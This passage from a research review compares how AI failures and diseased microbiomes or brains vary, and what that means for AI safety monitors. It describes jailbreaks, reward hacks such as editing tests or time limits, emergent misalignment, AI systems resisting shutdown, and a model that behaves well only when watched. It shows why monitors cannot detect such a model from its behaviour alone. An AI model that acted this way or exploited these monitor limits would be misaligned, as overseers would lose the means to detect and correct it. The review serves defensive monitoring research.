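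*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (Haseeb and Tahir, 2026) reports that models made misaligned by different training data relied partly on the same attention heads. Haseeb and Tahir fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B separately on bad medical, financial and sports advice, and ranked 368 heads by how strongly each pushed the activations in the misaligned direction. Three of the top five heads were the same in all three models. When the researchers replaced the outputs of each model's top five heads with those of the original model, misaligned answers fell from 39 to 23 percent in the medical model, from 51 to 13 percent in the financial one and from 42 to 11 percent in the sports one. Replacing the outputs of random heads from the same layers had much less effect. The test used only nine prompts.

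Different failures may also depend on some of the same weights. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports that removing the weights identified from one harmful subject often reduced the misalignment caused by training on another.

The evidence for a common cause comes from a narrow range of models and training data. Nadaf compared three finished models and found that harmful training had shifted their activations in very similar directions, with a similarity of 0.90, against 0.11 for random comparisons. Those models had learned from the same three kinds of advice that Haseeb and Tahir used, and each of the two studies used a single base model from the Qwen2.5 family. Li and colleagues' results suggest that the agreement would be weaker if one of the models had learned from code. In all this work, researchers caused the misalignment on purpose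 by training on bad examples, so the failures of an ordinary model may have less in common.

### Leaving out one kind of failure

A more direct way to test whether failures are scattered is to train a supervised detector on some kinds of failure and test it on another. If the detector catches the new kind, the failures must share something that distinguishes them from acceptable cases.

Hawkins, Pramar and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks*, trained a small language model to separate ordinary prompts from jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to get a model to ignore its safety rules. They repeated the training for each of five types of jailbreak, leaving that type out of the training data. The AUROC on the omitted type was always at least 0.99. The detector missed at most 4 percent of four of the types and 8 percent of the fifth,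 which consists of moral arguments for breaking the rules. When the training data included every type, it missed 1.7 percent of jailbreaks.

Three of the five types were closely related, so the detector had usually seen something similar to the one left out. The moral appeals were the most distinctive type, and Hawkins and colleagues conclude that more distinctive jailbreaks are harder to detect. The types seem to share a subject. Jailbreaks often discuss the model itself, its developer and its rules, which ordinary requests rarely do.

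These results probably make new jailbreaks look easier to catch than they are. A classifier with an accuracy of just over 80 percent assigned many of the type labels, so some prompts of the type meant to be left out may have stayed in the training data. Nearly all the prompts also came from one collection. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) recommends a stricter test that leaves out a whole dataset, so that the detector is trained on nothing from the source it is tested on. Also, users write jailbreaks, so a detector that recognises them may not recognise an AI system's own failures.

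Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *AutoMonitor-Bench*, tested transfer between kinds of model misbehaviour and got much worse results. They fine-tuned a small Qwen3 model on safety violations in code to judge whether a response was acceptable. When tested on the same kind of violation, it missed none, compared with 59 percent for the original model, and it wrongly flagged only 3 percent of acceptable responses. But it missed 86 percent of specification gaming in code, in which a model exploits a loophole in the task instead of doing what the user wanted.

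Training on all the available data, which did not include specification gaming, also made it harder to catch. The detector missed 70 percent of specification gaming, compared with 49 percent for the original model. This may be partly because training made the detector less likely to raise alarms in general, since its false alarm rate fell overall. After training on questions about bias and flattery, the detector missed few failures of almost any kind, but it flagged between 64 and 93 percent of acceptable cases.

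Feng and colleagues' guard model was similarly uneven, catching nearly half of jailbreaks but no insecure code without having trained on either. Only some kinds of failure evidently have enough in common for a detector trained on one to catch another. A developer can't tell in advance whether a supervised monitor will catch the next kind of failure, which is a good reason to keep a one-class monitor alongside it.

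### Comparing runs with one another

Reward hacking, which is closely related to specification gaming, means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in how the work is graded, for example by changing a test so that faulty code passes. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) presents TRACE, a benchmark of 517 coding runs. Of these, 249 are honest and the rest contain reward hacks of 54 kinds. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the runs, and three software engineers checked them.

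Deshpande and colleagues asked language models to find the hacks, judging runs either one at a time or in groups of up to ten. They calculated F1 separately for hacked and honest runs and averaged the two scores. GPT-5.2, the best model they tested, scored 0.45 on single runs, where random guessing would score about 0.50, and 0.63 on groups. Claude Opus 4.5 improved the most with groups, because on single runs it missed nearly all the hacks, though it never flagged an honest run.

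The models were also better at naming the type of hack when 90 percent of the runs in a group contained no hacks than when only 25 percent did. This supports the idea behind one-class monitoring, that examples of normal work make abnormal work easier to see. It also suggests that hacks may no longer stand out if most runs in a group contain them.

TRACE does not test whether different kinds of hack resemble one another, because Deshpande and colleagues never trained a detector on some kinds and tested it on others. Their models did not learn from labelled hacks. GPT-5.2 is also well behind today's best models.

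### Transfer to a new model

A detector can also transfer from one AI model to another. In *LEMON*, Bar-Shalom, Geva and colleagues (2026) trained a supervised monitor on attention maps from several language models, then applied it to other models without any labelled examples from them. Attention maps record how much each token draws on each earlier token in every attention head.

Two models may have similar heads in different positions, because shuffling the heads within a layer, with matching changes to the weights, leaves the layer's output unchanged. Bar-Shalom and colleagues illustrated this with a feature linked to hallucination, in which a model makes things up. Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B both have 32 layers of 32 heads, but the feature's values at matching positions had a correlation of only 0.04. LEMON therefore calculates a score that does not depend on the order of the heads.

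Across 16 models and six datasets, LEMON beat the best existing method by up to 0.14 in AUROC. It also produces a score after every token, so an operator can stop a bad answer partway through. It adds less than 8 percent overhead to text generation.

LEMON's success on new models is useful for companies that often change models. Dubey's monitor, by contrast, did little better than chance when it moved from Qwen to Llama. But LEMON learned from labelled hallucinations and jailbreaks, and its tests on new models covered the same two problems. Its success suggests that hallucinations leave similar traces in different models, but not that different failures, such as hallucinations and reward hacks, leave similar traces in the same model.

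### Failures that look like ordinary work

Failures can be hard to tell apart even when an AI system has no hidden purpose. Yang and colleagues collected cases in which a model answered a question correctly, then changed to a wrong answer after they added a misleading cue. The wrong answer looks like an ordinary mistake unless the reader compares it with the first.

In tests, monitors raised few false alarms on such cases but missed many of the failures. Prompting them to quote evidence made it easier to catch safety violations, which often appear in a particular line of text, but helped little with misleading cues, which can affect the reasoning throughout. A monitor that can identify the cue could instead rerun the question without it.

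Reward hacks can also look like ordinary work. In one TRACE run, an agent changed a time limit instead of making slow code faster. The models that Deshpande and colleagues tested were fairly good at identifying hacks that tampered with tests, but much worse at identifying hacks that could be recognised only by understanding what the user wanted. They often accepted a run because the user in it was satisfied, or mistook a hack for poor engineering. A one-class monitor would have the same problem if its normal class contained a lot of mediocre code written in good faith.

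### Different goals, similar conduct

Instrumental convergence is the argument that systems with very different goals may act alike, because the same intermediate steps help with most goals. Steve Omohundro made the case in 2008 and Nick Bostrom developed it in 2012. A system whose goal is to prove theorems and one whose goal is to make money would both benefit from more computing power and information. Both would also do better if nobody switched them off or changed their goals.

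If the argument is right, systems with unrelated wrong goals might fail in similar ways, for example by resisting shutdown or seeking access they do not need. Failures would then be less scattered and easier for a supervised detector to catch. But many of the same steps serve good goals. An agent running a large analysis may have a good reason to ask for more computing power, so a monitor can infer little about the agent's purpose from the request alone.

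Good behaviour can also be a means to another goal. As long as people can retrain a system or shut it down, doing its assigned work well helps it keep almost any long-term goal, including one they would reject. A trustworthy system and an untrustworthy one could therefore behave identically for a long time.

The argument depends on whether AI systems have lasting goals and plan for them. A model whose only goal is to finish its current task gains little from surviving beyond it. Hägele and colleagues found that errors became more incoherent on longer tasks, which is some evidence against such planning in the older models they tested.

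Failures can also resemble one another for a different reason. The benchmark by Domingues and colleagues includes questions about whether an AI should gain power, avoid human monitoring, act independently of oversight or replace human overseers. After harmful fine-tuning, Δ averaged between 0.22 and 0.27 on each of these subjects. Instrumental convergence could explain why they rise together, but so could the general bad character that Nadaf describes. Bad character seems to fit better here, because discrimination also rose by 0.24 and is not obviously useful for achieving other goals.

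### Acceptable behaviour under observation

The hardest case is a system that behaves acceptably only because it expects people to see what it does. Overseers would object to its reasons, but no boundary drawn around its observed behaviour can reveal the problem, because that behaviour is acceptable.

Let p be the distribution of records (answers, actions or whole trajectories) that a trustworthy system produces, and q the distribution that the other system produces while people are watching. If a monitor flags a share f of the first system's records and a share t of the second's, then

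t − f ≤ d(p, q)

Here d is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities the two systems assign to any set of records. The inequality holds because the records a monitor flags are one such set. If the two systems behave identically, d is 0 and the monitor flags both equally often. If d is 0.02, a monitor with a false positive rate of 1 percent can flag at most 3 percent of the untrustworthy system's records.

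The limit applies to supervised detectors as well as one-class ones, and better algorithms or more training data cannot raise it. Small differences can add up over many records from the same system. With 20 independent records, the limit on t − f could rise from 0.02 to as much as 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 0.33. But if the observed behaviour is identical, more records do not help.

A related problem has appeared in research on emergent misalignment. Domingues and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Dubiński and colleagues in which some attempts to repair misaligned models left them able to pass standard tests but still misbehaving in certain contexts. Even if the models weren't behaving well because they were being tested, a monitor trained on their test behaviour would have learned nothing about the contexts in which they failed.

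Internal features could help because two systems can give the same answers for different reasons, which can make d larger for activations than for answers. It can't be smaller, because a model computes its answers from its activations. Mechanistic anomaly detection relies on this. In Johnston and colleagues' tests, for example, detectors worked about as well when the correct and faulty rules gave the same answer as when they gave different answers.

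A one-class monitor needs normal examples that are free of the problem it is meant to detect. If developers collect activations from an untrustworthy system while it is behaving well, those activations will reflect whatever process makes it behave well. The monitor may flag a later change in that process, but it will classify the process itself as normal. To detect a bad process before it changes, developers need examples from a system they have other reasons to trust, or independent knowledge of what the process looks like inside the model.

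Nadaf's method could provide such knowledge, because it finds the reckless persona by changing a prompt, without examples of failure. But Nadaf used the result to change models' behaviour, not to monitor them, and a model acting as a reckless adviser may look quite different internally from one that behaves well only when observed.

The same work suggests testing a model by intervening in it as well as observing it. Nadaf tried to remove misalignment from a trained model by editing its weights, then added the persona directions back at increasing strength. The edited model began to favour misaligned answers at the same strength as the unedited one, so the edit had not removed the underlying tendency. Nadaf measured this by comparing the probabilities the models gave to prepared answers, and did not check whether the edited model would write misaligned answers itself.

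## Dispersion as a sign of disease in microbiomes

Researchers can't easily tell whether AI failures naturally vary more than acceptable behaviour, partly because they often have to cause the failures themselves. Microbiologists have tested the same idea on thousands of people and animals. A microbiome is the community of microbes that lives in or on an animal, and researchers can describe it by the share of each kind of bacterium in a sample. If the Anna Karenina principle holds, diseased communities differ from one another more than healthy ones do.

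### From gut types to a general principle

Holmes, Harris and Quince (2012), in *Dirichlet Multinomial Mixtures*, came across the pattern while looking for natural types of gut community. They analysed samples from 154 people, all of them twins or mothers of twins. In their model, each type of community has an average composition and a precision, θ, which says how closely its members keep to that average. If a bacterium has an average share m, its share varies between communities of that type with a standard deviation of

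√[m(1 − m) / (θ + 1)]

For an average share of 20 percent, the standard deviation is 4 percentage points if θ is 99 and 20 points if θ is 3. The model can therefore distinguish types by their dispersion as well as by their average composition.

Four types of community fitted the data best, two fairly uniform and two much more variable. Holmes and colleagues found no significant effect of body mass on the communities overall, but obese twins more often belonged to the variable types. They suggested that obesity makes a disturbed gut community more likely rather than producing a characteristic one, and that communities can be disturbed in many ways. In a second dataset, people with Crohn's disease of the ileum, the last part of the small intestine, also had more variable communities.

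Researchers studying type 1 diabetes and Crohn's disease independently reached the same idea and chose the same metaphor. Zaneveld, McMinds and Vega Thurber (2017), in *Stress and stability*, brought these findings together and proposed a general principle for animals under stress. Animals normally use their immune systems and beneficial microbes to limit which microbes can live on them. When stress weakens these controls, chance can determine which microbes move in, so stressed animals may end up with different communities.

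Zaneveld and colleagues had become interested in the principle while studying corals. They expected pollution and overfishing to switch the corals' microbes from one stable state to another, but found no such switch in three years of data. Instead, contact with seaweed made the microbial communities less alike, and the corals lost tissue. They also cite wild chimpanzees infected with SIV, a relative of HIV, whose gut communities became more varied. This change was pronounced only from about five months before death, so it would have given little warning for most of the infection.

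### Measuring dispersion

The standard test is PERMDISP, which the statistician Marti Anderson introduced in 2006. It has five steps:

1. Calculate the distance between every pair of samples. A common choice is the Bray–Curtis distance, ½ Σ |xᵢ − yᵢ|, where xᵢ and yᵢ are the shares of bacterium i in the two samples.
2. Place the samples in a space where the distances between points match these values.
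3. Find the centre of each group and measure how far each sample lies from the centre of its own group.
4. Compare the average distances of the groups.
5. Move the groups so that their centres coincide, reassign the samples to groups at random, and repeat steps 3 and 4 thousands of times. The p-value is the share of these shuffles that give a difference at least as large as the real one.

For example, suppose three people have the same three kinds of bacteria. The shares are 50, 30 and 20 percent in the first person, 40, 40 and 20 percent in the second, and 10, 10 and 80 percent in the third. The distance between the first and second people is 0.10, and between the first and third it is 0.60.

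PERMDISP does not detect location shifts, because it compares each sample with the centre of its own group. A one-class monitor measures each sample's distance from the healthy centre, so its scores reflect both location and dispersion. If diseased samples have an average squared distance s² from their own centre, and that centre lies a distance Δ from the healthy one, their average squared distance from the healthy centre is s² + Δ². A disease that makes communities more alike can therefore raise anomaly scores if it also shifts them far enough.

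### Confusing a shift with dispersion

A companion test, PERMANOVA, is used to detect location shifts by comparing the variation between groups with the variation within them. The ratio should average about 1 if the groups have the same centre, but it may not if one group is larger and the other more dispersed. Suppose 90 healthy and 10 diseased communities share a centre, and the diseased ones typically lie twice as far from it as the healthy ones. The ratio then averages about 2.9, which suggests a shift that does not exist. With 10 healthy and 90 diseased communities, it averages about 0.35, so the test could miss a real shift. Using groups of equal size largely avoids the problem.

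A location shift can also look like dispersion if only some members of a group have moved. If a share f of the group moves a distance Δ in the same direction, the variance in that direction rises by f(1 − f)Δ². For example, if the variance starts at 1 and Δ is 4, the variance rises to 5 when half the group has moved and returns to 1 when everyone has. Zaneveld and colleagues describe this case and suggest comparing mild with severe stress, because random disturbance should keep increasing dispersion as the stress gets worse.

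In a cited study of the oral microbiomes of 1,204 people, dispersion was lowest among people who had never smoked, higher among former smokers and highest among current smokers. This fits random disturbance, but it would also fit a partial shift in which the microbiomes of no more than half of the current smokers had moved.

Combining several diseases under one label has a similar effect, because each may shift communities in its own direction. Likewise, a group of AI failures containing loops, tool errors and invented figures could look dispersed even if every loop were nearly identical. Antibiotics and uneven sampling can also create false dispersion in microbiome data.

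Zaneveld and colleagues propose an experiment to separate the two effects. Some germ-free animals would receive microbes from a single diseased donor, and others would receive a mixture from many. If the disease only adds dispersion, mixing should average it out and give a community close to a healthy one. A shift that all the donors share would remain after mixing.

### A mixed record

In *A Metagenomic Meta-analysis Reveals Functional Signatures of Health and Disease* (2019), Armour, Nayfach and colleagues combined data on 1,473 people from eight studies. They compared the functions of the microbes' genes, since different bacteria can perform the same function. Dispersion was higher in people with colorectal cancer, Crohn's disease or liver cirrhosis than in healthy people, but lower in people with obesity. They detected no difference for type 2 diabetes, ulcerative colitis or rheumatoid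 arthritis.

The cancer result may partly come from combining different conditions, because the group included people with precancerous growths. When Armour and colleagues left out those with advanced growths, the AUROC of a supervised classifier rose from 0.60 to 0.72.

In *Testing the Anna Karenina Principle in Human Microbiome-Associated Diseases*, Ma (2020) examined 27 studies and found that about half of the cases followed the principle, a quarter showed the reverse and a quarter neither. Increases in dispersion were about twice as common as decreases. If increases and decreases were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would happen by chance roughly a fifth to a quarter of the time with so few studies.

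Even within one disease, different conditions can have opposite effects on dispersion. *Dysbiotic microbiome variation in colorectal cancer patients is linked to lifestyles* (Hoang, Kim and colleagues, 2023) covers 331 patients in Seoul before surgery. Microbial communities varied more among patients who had smoked, had drunk alcohol or had diabetes than among those who had not, but varied less among patients with obesity or high blood pressure.

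All five differences were highly statistically significant but small. The median score was 0.812 for people who had smoked and 0.790 for those who never had, while the middle half of the scores in each group spanned about 0.18. If the scores are roughly Gaussian and each one compares two patients, a random pair of smokers would differ more than a random pair of non-smokers only about 55 percent of the time. The p-values may also overstate the evidence because the pairs are not independent. The 65 smokers form 2,080 pairs, and each smoker appears in 64 of them.

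The direction of the results is also slightly uncertain. Hoang and colleagues call their score a similarity index but treat higher values as greater variation. The name is probably wrong, since gut communities from different people often have distances of around 0.8. But if the score does measure similarity, all five results would reverse.

Obesity has given especially inconsistent results:

| Source | People studied | Variation among obese people |
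|---|---|---|
| Holmes and colleagues | Twins and their mothers | Higher, because more of them had variable community types |
| Armour and colleagues | Participants in several studies | Lower, in gene functions |
| Ma | Obese and lean people | Higher |
| Hoang and colleagues | Patients with colorectal cancer | Lower |

Hoang and colleagues suggest that their lower cut-off for obesity, a body mass index of 25, may explain why they disagree with Ma. Their patients also all had cancer, and the four analyses measured variation in different ways.

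Diseases with one specific cause may be more likely to reduce dispersion. Zaneveld and colleagues expected lower dispersion when a single microbe takes over, as *Staphylococcus aureus* does in some eczema flare-ups. *Microbiome networks and change-point analysis reveal key community changes* (2019) reports that, in people with cystic fibrosis, variation was lower during flare-ups of lung disease than between flare-ups. One possible explanation is that particular microbes cause the flare-ups and shift the lungs from one stable microbial community to another.

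Controlled experiments can show more clearly that a stressor causes the dispersion. In *A short-term sublethal oral exposure to microcystin-LR disrupts cecal microbiome homeostasis* (2025), researchers gave mallards a toxin that some blue-green algae produce. The average composition of the birds' active gut microbes did not shift, but the number of kinds of active microbes varied more among exposed birds than among unexposed ones. Differences in what the microbes were doing were even clearer.

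Williams, Hammer and Williams (2024), in *Diversity alone does not reliably indicate the healthiness of an animal microbiome*, argue that researchers have not adequately tested dispersion as a sign of ill health. Apparently healthy pandas, meerkats and bumble bees can have highly variable gut communities, while voles exposed to radiation near Chernobyl had more stable and constrained communities than unexposed voles. Changes in the microbiome can be a normal part of growing up or ageing, and some may help an animal adapt. Williams and colleagues therefore recommend measuring health directly and establishing what is normal for each species, much as Dubey's monitor needed a new baseline for each language model.

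### Healthy variety and confounders

In humans, the normal class may be too varied for the principle to hold. In *Problems with the concept of gut microbiota dysbiosis*, Brüssow (2019) says the principle seems to fit the vaginal microbiome but doubts that it fits the gut. The abundance of common gut bacteria varied substantially among healthy Belgian adults, and about 70 measured factors, such as diet and medication, explained only a small part of this variation. In Bangladesh, gut communities changed considerably from week to week in healthy children and from day to day in healthy adults.

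Brüssow also objects to circular definitions of dysbiosis, the usual word for an unhealthy microbiome. If researchers define it as any departure from healthy people's microbiomes, finding it in sick people does not show that it made them sick, because the illness or its treatment may have changed the microbes. For example, metformin, a common diabetes drug, changes gut bacteria, so differences between treated patients and healthy people may come from the drug rather than the disease.

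Vujkovic-Cvijin, Sklar and colleagues (2020), in *Host variables confound gut microbiota studies of human disease*, warn that other differences between people with and without a disease can produce false findings about it. Differences between studies can matter even more. In Armour and colleagues' obesity data, the study a person took part in accounted for 18.1 percent of the variation in gene functions, and obesity for 1.2 percent. Most of the studies came from different countries, so Armour and colleagues suspect that diet and other local differences cause much of the variation between studies.

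In *Dissecting the Ecological Structure of Health and Disease*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied the problem on a much larger scale, with 20,178 gut samples from 36 countries and more than 50 diseases. Healthy and ill people differed clearly in the composition of their gut communities, but the difference shrank markedly after adjustment for confounders, including differences between studies.

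Dispersion held up better. Zhu and colleagues described each sample as a mixture of three common bacterial patterns, and the strength of all three varied more among ill people. In this simplified description, ill people's samples also lay farther from their group's centre, even after adjustment. However, Zhu and colleagues learned the patterns from healthy samples alone, partly because this separated the two groups better, so the method may have favoured this result. And among people with schizophrenia, only two of the three patterns varied more than in healthy people.

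### Varied communities with shared features

Diseased communities can vary more than healthy ones and still share features that a supervised detector can use. In *Anna Karenina and the subgingival microbiome associated with periodontitis* (2021), Altabtbaei, Maney and colleagues studied bacteria from below the gum line in 59 people with severe gum disease and 25 with healthy gums. They counted a gene as shared if at least 80 percent of a group had it. By this measure, healthy people shared 73 percent of genes and patients shared 47 percent.

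Patients with chronic gum disease shared just 34 percent. Zaneveld and colleagues had predicted the opposite for this disease because they expected its microbes to support one another and form a stable community.

The sampling may have exaggerated the difference. Altabtbaei and colleagues combined bacteria from 15 places in each healthy mouth but took samples from only three places in each diseased mouth. Combining samples from more places averages out local variation and makes rare genes easier to find, so healthy people would look more alike even if the disease had no effect on dispersion.

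A supervised classifier trained on the genes nevertheless correctly identified 87 percent of patients and 91 percent of healthy people. When trained on the kinds of bacteria instead, it correctly identified 72 percent of patients and 78 percent of healthy people. The genes probably worked better because different bacteria can adapt to diseased gums in similar ways, for example by living with little oxygen.

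Some features are common to several diseases. *Meta-analysis of gut microbiome studies identifies disease-specific and shared responses* (Duvallet, Gibbons and colleagues, 2017) compared 28 studies of ten diseases and found consistent patterns of change. Armour and colleagues similarly found that 78 percent of the gene functions linked to any of their seven diseases were linked to at least two. But the direction of the change could differ between diseases. Genes for transporting cobalt and nickel, for example, were rarer than normal in Crohn's disease and more common in cirrhosis.

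These common features did not make a good general detector. When Armour and colleagues trained one classifier to distinguish healthy people from people with any of the seven diseases, its AUROC was 0.67. Separate classifiers for Crohn's disease and cirrhosis reached 0.95 and 0.90.

### From groups to individuals

A clear difference between groups may do little to help diagnose one person. Suppose healthy samples lie an average of 0.50 from their centre and diseased ones 0.53, with a standard deviation of 0.10 in both groups. The p-value would typically be about 0.35 with 20 people per group and about 0.003 with 200. But the AUROC would stay at about 0.58, because adding participants would not make any individual easier to classify.

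Peleg and colleagues used KADAIF, their modified isolation forest, to test how well dispersion identifies individuals with disease. They mixed gut samples from healthy people and people with inflammatory bowel disease, then scored every sample without using labels. The AUROC was 0.82 even when half the samples came from people with the disease.

This is strong evidence of greater dispersion in that dataset. If two groups of equal size differ only in location, neither is more anomalous than the other, so an anomaly detector without labels should score about 0.5. The diseased samples were easier to isolate because they were more spread out.

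Peleg and colleagues then repeated the test with heart and metabolic conditions, using equal numbers of patients and healthy people for each. The average AUROC was only 0.638. The table lists several of the results and the share of patients KADAIF would detect at a 5 percent false positive rate if the scores followed the Gaussian pattern used earlier.

| Condition | AUROC | Patients caught |
|---|---|---|
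| Inflammatory bowel disease | 0.82 | 36% |
| Obesity, eligible for weight-loss surgery | 0.726 | 21% |
| Type 2 diabetes | 0.696 | 18% |
| Obesity, not eligible for surgery | 0.677 | 16% |
| Chronic coronary artery disease with heart failure | 0.642 | 13% |
| Metabolic syndrome | 0.576 | 8% |

More severe conditions were easier to detect, as one would expect if illness gradually weakens the body's control over its microbes. But the detector would miss about four in five patients even for the most detectable heart or metabolic condition. Obese people also scored as more unusual than healthy people, which agrees with the results of Holmes and colleagues and of Ma, but not with those of Armour and colleagues.

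A monitor trained only on healthy samples might do better, because patients made up half the data in these tests and so influenced what counted as unusual. In Peleg and colleagues' simulations, the AUROC often exceeded 0.9 when few samples were anomalous. But some of those simulations involved much easier tasks than diagnosing disease, such as picking out samples from other parts of the body among gut samples.

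Comparing people with their own past samples may also help, since it removes lasting differences between people. Peleg and colleagues scored almost daily samples from one man, comparing each with his samples from the previous 60 days. The score peaked during both bouts of diarrhoea he had on a long trip abroad, while a standard isolation forest showed almost no change. However, his diet and the way his samples were stored also changed on the trip, and either could have made his samples look unusual without any illness.

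## Dispersion in brain scans and tumours

Brain scans can also look unusual for reasons unrelated to illness. Grey matter, the tissue that contains most of the brain's nerve cell bodies, shrinks with age, and two scanners can give different readings for the same person. Researchers adjust for these differences with normative modelling, which estimates the healthy range of a measurement for a person's age, sex and scanner, then shows where that person falls outside it.

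### A growth chart for the brain

Marquand, Rezek and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding Heterogeneity in Clinical Cohorts Using Normative Models*, compare normative modelling to a growth chart, which tells a doctor whether a child's height is unusual for the child's age. They wanted an alternative to comparing the average patient with the average healthy person. That comparison treats both groups as well defined, although people with the same psychiatric diagnosis may have little in common. Like a one-class method, a normative model can be built from data on the healthy group alone.

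A model first learns to predict a measurement, such as the volume of one brain region, from the characteristics of healthy people. The score for a new person is

z = (y − ŷ) / √(σ² + σₙ²)

Here y is the measured volume, ŷ is the predicted volume, σₙ is the normal variation among healthy people and σ is the model's uncertainty about its prediction. Suppose the model predicts 5.0 millilitres for a 30-year-old and 4.4 for a 60-year-old, and the denominator is 0.5 for both. A volume of 3.6 gives a z-score of −2.8 for the younger person, which is very unusual, but only −1.6 for the older one. An AI monitor that accounts for an agent's task makes the same kind of adjustment.

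The uncertainty term increases σ for people unlike those in the training data. If few of the healthy volunteers were over 60, σ is larger for a 70-year-old and the z-score is closer to zero. This avoids false alarms in medicine, but an AI monitor that used the same formula would be least likely to flag a given deviation in situations where it had the least training data.

Marquand and colleagues tried the method on 491 healthy people who played a gambling game in a scanner. They predicted each person's brain response to rewards from how strongly the person preferred a small reward now to a larger one later. Twenty-two people had at least one brain region that departed significantly from the prediction, but no region did so in more than three people. Among the fifth of participants with the largest negative departures, larger departures correlated only weakly (0.22) with more symptoms of hyperactivity.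 Other very hyperactive people fitted the model well, so an anomaly detector would have missed them.

### Different regions, shared circuits

In *Regional, circuit and network heterogeneity of brain abnormalities in psychiatric disorders*, Segal, Parkes and colleagues (2023) report the most detailed test of whether psychiatric patients' brains depart from normal in the same places. They trained a normative model of grey matter volume in 1,032 brain regions on 1,196 healthy people, then applied it to 1,294 patients across six diagnoses and 269 other healthy people. They counted a volume as an extreme deviation if it was more than 2.6 standard deviations from the model's prediction.

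The table shows, for each group, the highest share of people with an extreme negative deviation in any one region.

| Group | People | Highest share in one region |
|---|---|---|
| Attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) | 153 | 3.3% |
| Autism | 202 | 5.0% |
| Bipolar disorder | 228 | 5.3% |
| Depression | 161 | 6.2% |
| Obsessive–compulsive disorder | 167 | 4.2% |
| Schizophrenia | 383 | 5.0% |
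| Healthy comparison group | 269 | 3.0% |

Extreme negative deviations were nevertheless common, and more than 75 percent of people in every group, including the healthy one, had at least one. This is expected when so many regions are measured. If z-scores follow a Gaussian distribution, 0.47 percent fall below −2.6, which gives each healthy person an average of 4.8 extreme deviations across 1,032 regions. The healthy comparison group averaged 5.2 and the patients with schizophrenia 12.9. However, about half of all patients had fewer than three, so many of them looked much like healthy people.

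The low overlap is weaker evidence of scatter than it seems, because small changes that patients share mostly fall short of the threshold. If a disorder reduced the volume of the same region by one standard deviation in every patient, only 5.5 percent of patients would fall below −2.6 there. A shift of just 0.36 standard deviations in every region of every patient would produce an average of 12.9 extreme deviations per patient, the same as in schizophrenia. Segal and colleagues got similar results with a method that combines many thresholds, but that method also concentrates on large deviations. Their results do rule out a large change common to most patients, since a shift of two standard deviations, for example, would put 27 percent of patients below the threshold in the same region.

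Small shared changes and scattered extreme ones can also occur together. *Replicating extensive brain structural heterogeneity in individuals with schizophrenia and bipolar disorder* (Wolfers, Rokicki and colleagues, 2021) repeated an earlier study by the same team on two new groups of people from the Oslo area. Patients with schizophrenia again had less grey matter on average than healthy people in several parts of the brain. But at most 9.6 percent of these patients had an extreme negative deviation at any single location, compared with at most 3.5 percent of healthy people.

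Patients whose deviations lie in different places still have similar symptoms, and Segal and colleagues suspected that this is because the affected regions belong to the same circuits. For every region with an extreme deviation, they used scans of 150 other healthy people to find the areas whose activity normally rises and falls with it. They then calculated the share of people in each group who had at least one deviation linked to a given area. Across the diagnoses, the highest share for any one area ranged from 39 percent for ADHD to 53 percent for schizophrenia.

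They also grouped the 1,032 regions into ten larger networks and structures, and counted a network or structure as affected if any region in it had an extreme deviation. Across the two analyses, overlap among people with the same diagnosis reached 56 percent.

Much of this increase comes from using broader categories. A network with many regions is more likely to include a deviation, just as a monitor is more likely to raise a false alarm during a long run. With 100 regions and an independent 0.5 percent chance in each, about 39 percent of people would have at least one deviation by chance. A comparison with healthy people is therefore essential. In the circuit analysis, the highest share among them was already 33 percent.

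Patients could also overlap more than healthy people because they have more deviations. To check this, Segal and colleagues compared the results with those from the same number of deviations placed at random. Most of the differences between patients and healthy people disappeared. In the circuit analysis, differences remained in only three areas for bipolar disorder and one for depression. In the main network analysis, schizophrenia still affected one attention network more than expected, and ADHD affected another attention network and the medial temporal lobe.

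*Investigating the methodological foundation of lesion network mapping* (2026) gives another reason for caution. Lesion network mapping links damage in different parts of the brain to shared circuits, and Segal and colleagues adapted their circuit analysis from it. The paper re-examined data from several earlier studies and found that the method gives similar networks for very different conditions, and even for random brain changes, because it always uses the same map of healthy connections. The comparison with random deviations guards against this problem, so the few differences that remained after it are more convincing than the 53 percent figure.

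AI failures could likewise differ at one level of description and be similar at another. An agent that invents a sales figure and one that edits a failing test act differently, but both hide unfinished work. A supervised detector trained on the first failure might not recognise the second if its features described only individual actions, but it might if they captured concealment. Broader features also match more acceptable cases, however. In the brain scans, flagging everyone with a deviation linked to the area most often involved in schizophrenia would catch 53 percent of patients with the disorder but could also flag up to 33 percent of healthy people.

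### Limits on diagnosis

Extreme deviations are a poor way to identify individual patients. Elad, Cetin-Karayumak and colleagues (2021), in *Improving the predictive potential of diffusion MRI in schizophrenia using normative models*, studied white matter, the fibres that connect brain regions, in 601 people with schizophrenia and 512 healthy people. Their main measure is high where water moves mostly in one direction, as it does along orderly bundles of fibres. They calculated z-scores for 17 bundles and for the white matter average, and treated scores beyond about three standard deviations as extreme.

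Only 10.3 percent of patients had an extremely low score anywhere, compared with 7.2 percent of healthy people. The first five AUROCs in the table follow from the effect sizes that Elad and colleagues report, and the last two come from supervised classifiers they trained on patients and healthy people.

| What the score uses | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Share of a person's z-scores that are extreme | 0.52 |
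| The most extreme z-score | 0.54 |
| How much the person's z-scores vary | 0.55 |
| The average z-score | 0.61 |
| Share of z-scores in the range most typical of patients | 0.62 |
| Classifier using all 18 z-scores | 0.67 |
| Classifier using all z-scores for two more refined measures | 0.73 |

The z-scores that distinguished patients best lay between −3.36 and −0.6, mostly within the normal range. This suggests that schizophrenia shifts many measurements slightly in the same direction, so a monitor that flags only extreme values would discard most of the useful information. Even using the average z-score requires knowing from earlier research that patients typically have lower values. Elad and colleagues did not test a one-class score that uses the whole pattern, such as the Mahalanobis distance, so the gap between the first and last rows does not measure the value of labels alone.

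A much larger healthy group has not solved the problem. In *Normative age-related structural brain deviations underlying psychopathology*, Volkmer, Kubera and colleagues (2026) used a model that other researchers had trained on about 57,000 healthy people. They adjusted it to each of their four datasets using scans of additional healthy people, and calculated deviations in the thickness of the brain's outer layer and the volumes of deeper structures. They then used three of the datasets to train a supervised classifier to recognise schizophrenia spectrum disorders and tested it on the fourth, repeating this with each dataset as the test set.

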